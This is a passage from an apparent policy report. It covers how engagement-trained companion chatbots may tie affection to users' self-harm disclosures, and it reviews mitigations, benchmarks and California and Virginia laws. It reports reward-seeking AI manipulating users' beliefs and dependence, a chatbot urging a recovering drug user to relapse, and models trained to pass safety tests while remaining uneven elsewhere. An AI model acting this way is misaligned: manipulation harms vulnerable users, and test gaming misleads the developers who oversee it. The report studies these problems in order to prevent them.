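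Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose keeping the long-term reward but removing the part that comes from changing the user. They call a feature of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example. The system then chooses the action a that maximizes

U(a, Z_ā)

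where U is the total reward and Z_ā is how the delicate feature would have developed after some default action ā. An action earns nothing for its effect on that feature.

The paper's simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. A short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route.

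For a chatbot, the delicate feature could be how often a user is distressed. Holding that frequency at its default of 0.2 gives the contingent version 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10 = 13 messages a day, the same as the other version, so the three extra messages no longer count.

However, a path-specific objective doesn't remove the more basic reason for contingent warmth. If a tender reply keeps someone talking longer tonight because they were already distressed, the model is still rewarded for those extra messages. Similarly, the ice-cream agent still takes the short route if the person falls into the river by accident. A path-specific objective would therefore need to be combined with one of the designs that change the immediate reward.

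This approach also depends on what the developer allows the system to influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommender, treating users' tastes as something the system should not try to change, but their loyalty to the service as fair to influence. That may be reasonable for a news site. For a companion chatbot, loyalty could include dependence, and letting the system earn reward from that dependence might leave the main problem in place.

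In the simulation, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. They didn't stop the drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations shifted their tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate feature is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. If affection reinforces some users' disclosures, their behaviour isn't stable in this sense, and a chatbot could change it even without an incentive to do so.

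Carroll and colleagues would instead measure the change and penalize it. They train a model of users on past behaviour, predict how their tastes would develop with a new recommender, and compare that with a "natural" course, approximated by random recommendations. A penalty of this kind gives

engagement − ν × (engagement judged by the new tastes − engagement judged by the natural tastes)

If ν is 1, the first two quantities cancel, and the system's reward is only the value its choices would have for users whose tastes had developed naturally. In simulation, the penalized recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The short-sighted recommender did 40% worse than the penalized one on Carroll and colleagues' measure.

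Both methods would also remove an incentive against recovery. If a user's chance of distress fell from 0.2 to 0.1, an ordinary message count would drop from 13 to 11.5 a day and the chatbot would lose reward. With distress held at its natural level, recovery would not change the reward, so the developer would still need some measure of well-being to reward the chatbot for helping.

No published study has tested either method on a companion chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't generally identify these effects beyond a single step, so developers would need a simulation or further assumptions. For a person in distress, the "natural" course without the chatbot is largely guesswork.

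### Choosing versions with paired conversations

Releasing whichever candidate model brings the most people back can undo the benefit of careful training. The company could keep retention out of release decisions, but that alone wouldn't have been enough to block OpenAI's HH, because users also preferred its replies. The company also needs to test candidates for the specific fault it wants to prevent.

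Paired conversations could provide one. The developer writes two versions of the same conversation, identical except that one discloses harm. One simulated user might say, "I had an awful night and I hurt myself," and the other, "I had an awful night and I couldn't sleep." Raters who don't see the user's message score the affection in each reply, and the test calculates

gap = average of [A(reply to the harmful version) − A(reply to the matched version)]

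A company could reject any candidate whose warmth gap exceeded a set limit. With 1,000 pairs and warm replies about three-quarters of the time, the gap's margin of error would be roughly 0.04. The company would separately score whether the chatbot still offers safety help after the harmful version and avoids agreeing with hopeless beliefs or assisting with harm. Candidates would also need to reach a minimum level of warmth, because a chatbot that was equally cold to everyone would pass a test based only on the gap.

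*CoMPASS* (November 2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce one-sided attachment, uses something close to this method. Its instructions can move a simulated user in one of several directions, such as growing dependence, while a control user moves in none of them. The dependent user first defers to the chatbot on small matters, later asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally becomes reluctant to seek help elsewhere. The control user doesn't have to be cold, which makes the comparison fairer. Researchers could add a similar script in which the user goes from a bad day to an urge and then to an injury.

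A developer could still train a model to pass the test. If the scripts or close copies of them entered the training data, the model might become even-handed on the test but remain uneven elsewhere. New scripts and indirect wording would help. Longer conversations would too, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. A small average gap could also hide a large one for users with particular histories.

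Anderson and colleagues recommend rerunning the same well-being evaluations after every major update and publishing whether the new model has become more affirming or more withholding. Vecchione and colleagues warn that when a developer changes a companion without notice or consent, users can experience the change as a sudden break in a relationship. Replacing an unusually tender version with an even-handed one overnight might therefore hurt the users the change was meant to protect. Advance notice and a gradual change seem wiser, unless the old version is dangerous.

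### How the designs compare

| Design | Effect on the warmth gap | Main weakness | Tested on a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove engagement and approval | Stops them widening it | Leaves any gap already there | Not for this purpose |
| Remove them in sensitive conversations only | May reverse it | Rewards hints the classifier misses | Not for this purpose |
| Penalize uneven warmth | Shrinks it directly | May do so by cooling replies to harm | No |
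| Reward interest in coping and ordinary life | Gives safer messages an advantage | People and models can fake progress | No |
| Use hindsight or later ratings | Indirect | Outcomes are noisy and private | Yes, on shopping, restaurant and course advice |
| Remove gains from changing users | Ends one incentive to widen it | Ignores tonight's engagement | No, only in simulated settings |
| Test paired conversations before release | Detects it | Developers can train to the test | A similar test exists for attachment |

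Paired tests seem the best place to start. They are inexpensive, they directly measure whether a chatbot's warmth depends on harmful behaviour, and developers can run them without knowing how many users find its attention reinforcing. If the tests revealed a gap, the most direct fix would be to remove engagement from the reward, penalize uneven warmth, and set a minimum level of warmth. Developers could later measure users' well-being to see whether the change had helped anyone.

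### What developers have published

Developers' published safeguards mostly control who can use a chatbot and what it may write. According to JCOTS, OpenAI predicts which users are under 18 and gives them a restricted version, and says automated systems scan for severe distress or self-harm. Google has blocked its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors, expressing personal needs to them or acting as their companion. Meta says its characters don't hold age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm with teenagers, and lets parents turn the characters off. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in 2025.

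None of these measures specifies the reward used in training. Some would still leave a chatbot with little affection to tie to harm, because they stop it from acting as a companion, but they do this by removing the warmth altogether for one age group. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, nevertheless rates all of these companies' chatbots "high risk" or "unacceptable risk", and JCOTS notes that outsiders know little about how well the safeguards work.

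The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy for finding dangerous conversations, under which classifiers and reasoning models flag content and staff may review it. The company can then warn the user or restrict the account. This detection could make paired tests easier to build, because a system that recognises disclosures can also compare the replies that follow them. But users who expect a warning after mentioning self-harm may stop mentioning it.

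In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that thumbs-up data had weakened the main reward signal. It didn't report how the affection in the model's replies varied with the harm a user disclosed. Outsiders would learn more from seeing that figure for each release than from another list of blocked subjects.

### Whether any law reaches the reward

In 2025, California came close to regulating how companion chatbots reinforce user behaviour. The July draft of the state's bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", or from encouraging more engagement. A separate legislative analysis, also called *SB 243*, referred to such unpredictable rewards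 as a variable reinforcement schedule.

The committee's analysis illustrated the danger with an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot urged a recovering drug user to relapse. It didn't mention that the researchers had trained the chatbot on simulated approval. The example supported a rule about how chatbots are trained at least as well as one about what they may write.

The draft clause banned irregular rewards, but the problem here is warmth that depends on harm. The ban wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave its warmest reply after *every* reported injury, because that reward would be predictable. It might have covered a chatbot that sent kind messages at varying times, regardless of what the user had done. The wording on encouraging engagement was broader, but it applied to the chatbot's conduct and didn't clearly forbid a company from training on message counts or selecting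 versions by retention.

The clause was dropped. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), written in September, says that amendments had "significantly" narrowed the bill, and its list of provisions no longer includes any rule on rewards or engagement. It also records an objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which argued that the clause restricted speech and that the government would therefore need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The foundation doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could use.

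California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), approved by the governor on 13 October, requires operators to maintain a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A chatbot could meet the referral duty and still show users more affection when they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm than at any other time.

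As introduced in April 2026, California bill AB 1988 would require a warning and crisis contacts the first time a user credibly expressed a wish to harm themselves or others. After a second such message within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop talking until a human moderator had reviewed the case. This would bring in a person, which a chatbot can't do by itself. But it would also withdraw conversation because the user had disclosed again, much as a therapist withholds calls under the 24-hour rule. The bill would forbid operators from describing the pause as a punishment, but a lonely user might experience it as one and say less next time.

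Other states have passed provisions similar to the clause California abandoned. JCOTS reports that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and lists limits on "unpredictable reward systems" for minors among the common provisions. Its summaries of the main federal bills mention disclosures, age checks, break reminders and crisis resources, but no limit on training for engagement.

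Virginia's HB 635, which the legislature sent to JCOTS for study, would regulate training more directly by prohibiting companies from training a companion chatbot on a minor's messages without a parent's written consent. That would limit the data available for learning what holds a child's attention, though a company could still choose between versions of the chatbot by how often children returned. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require easy exits and a default model with limited sycophancy.

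Anderson and colleagues suggest a lighter rule requiring providers of products marketed for well-being to disclose what each mode optimizes. If the rule covered all companion chatbots, a regulator or parent could find out whether the provider had used return visits to help choose the version a child was using. The rule wouldn't ban any reply, so it might avoid some free-speech objections, but US courts haven't yet settled how far free-speech law protects chatbots.
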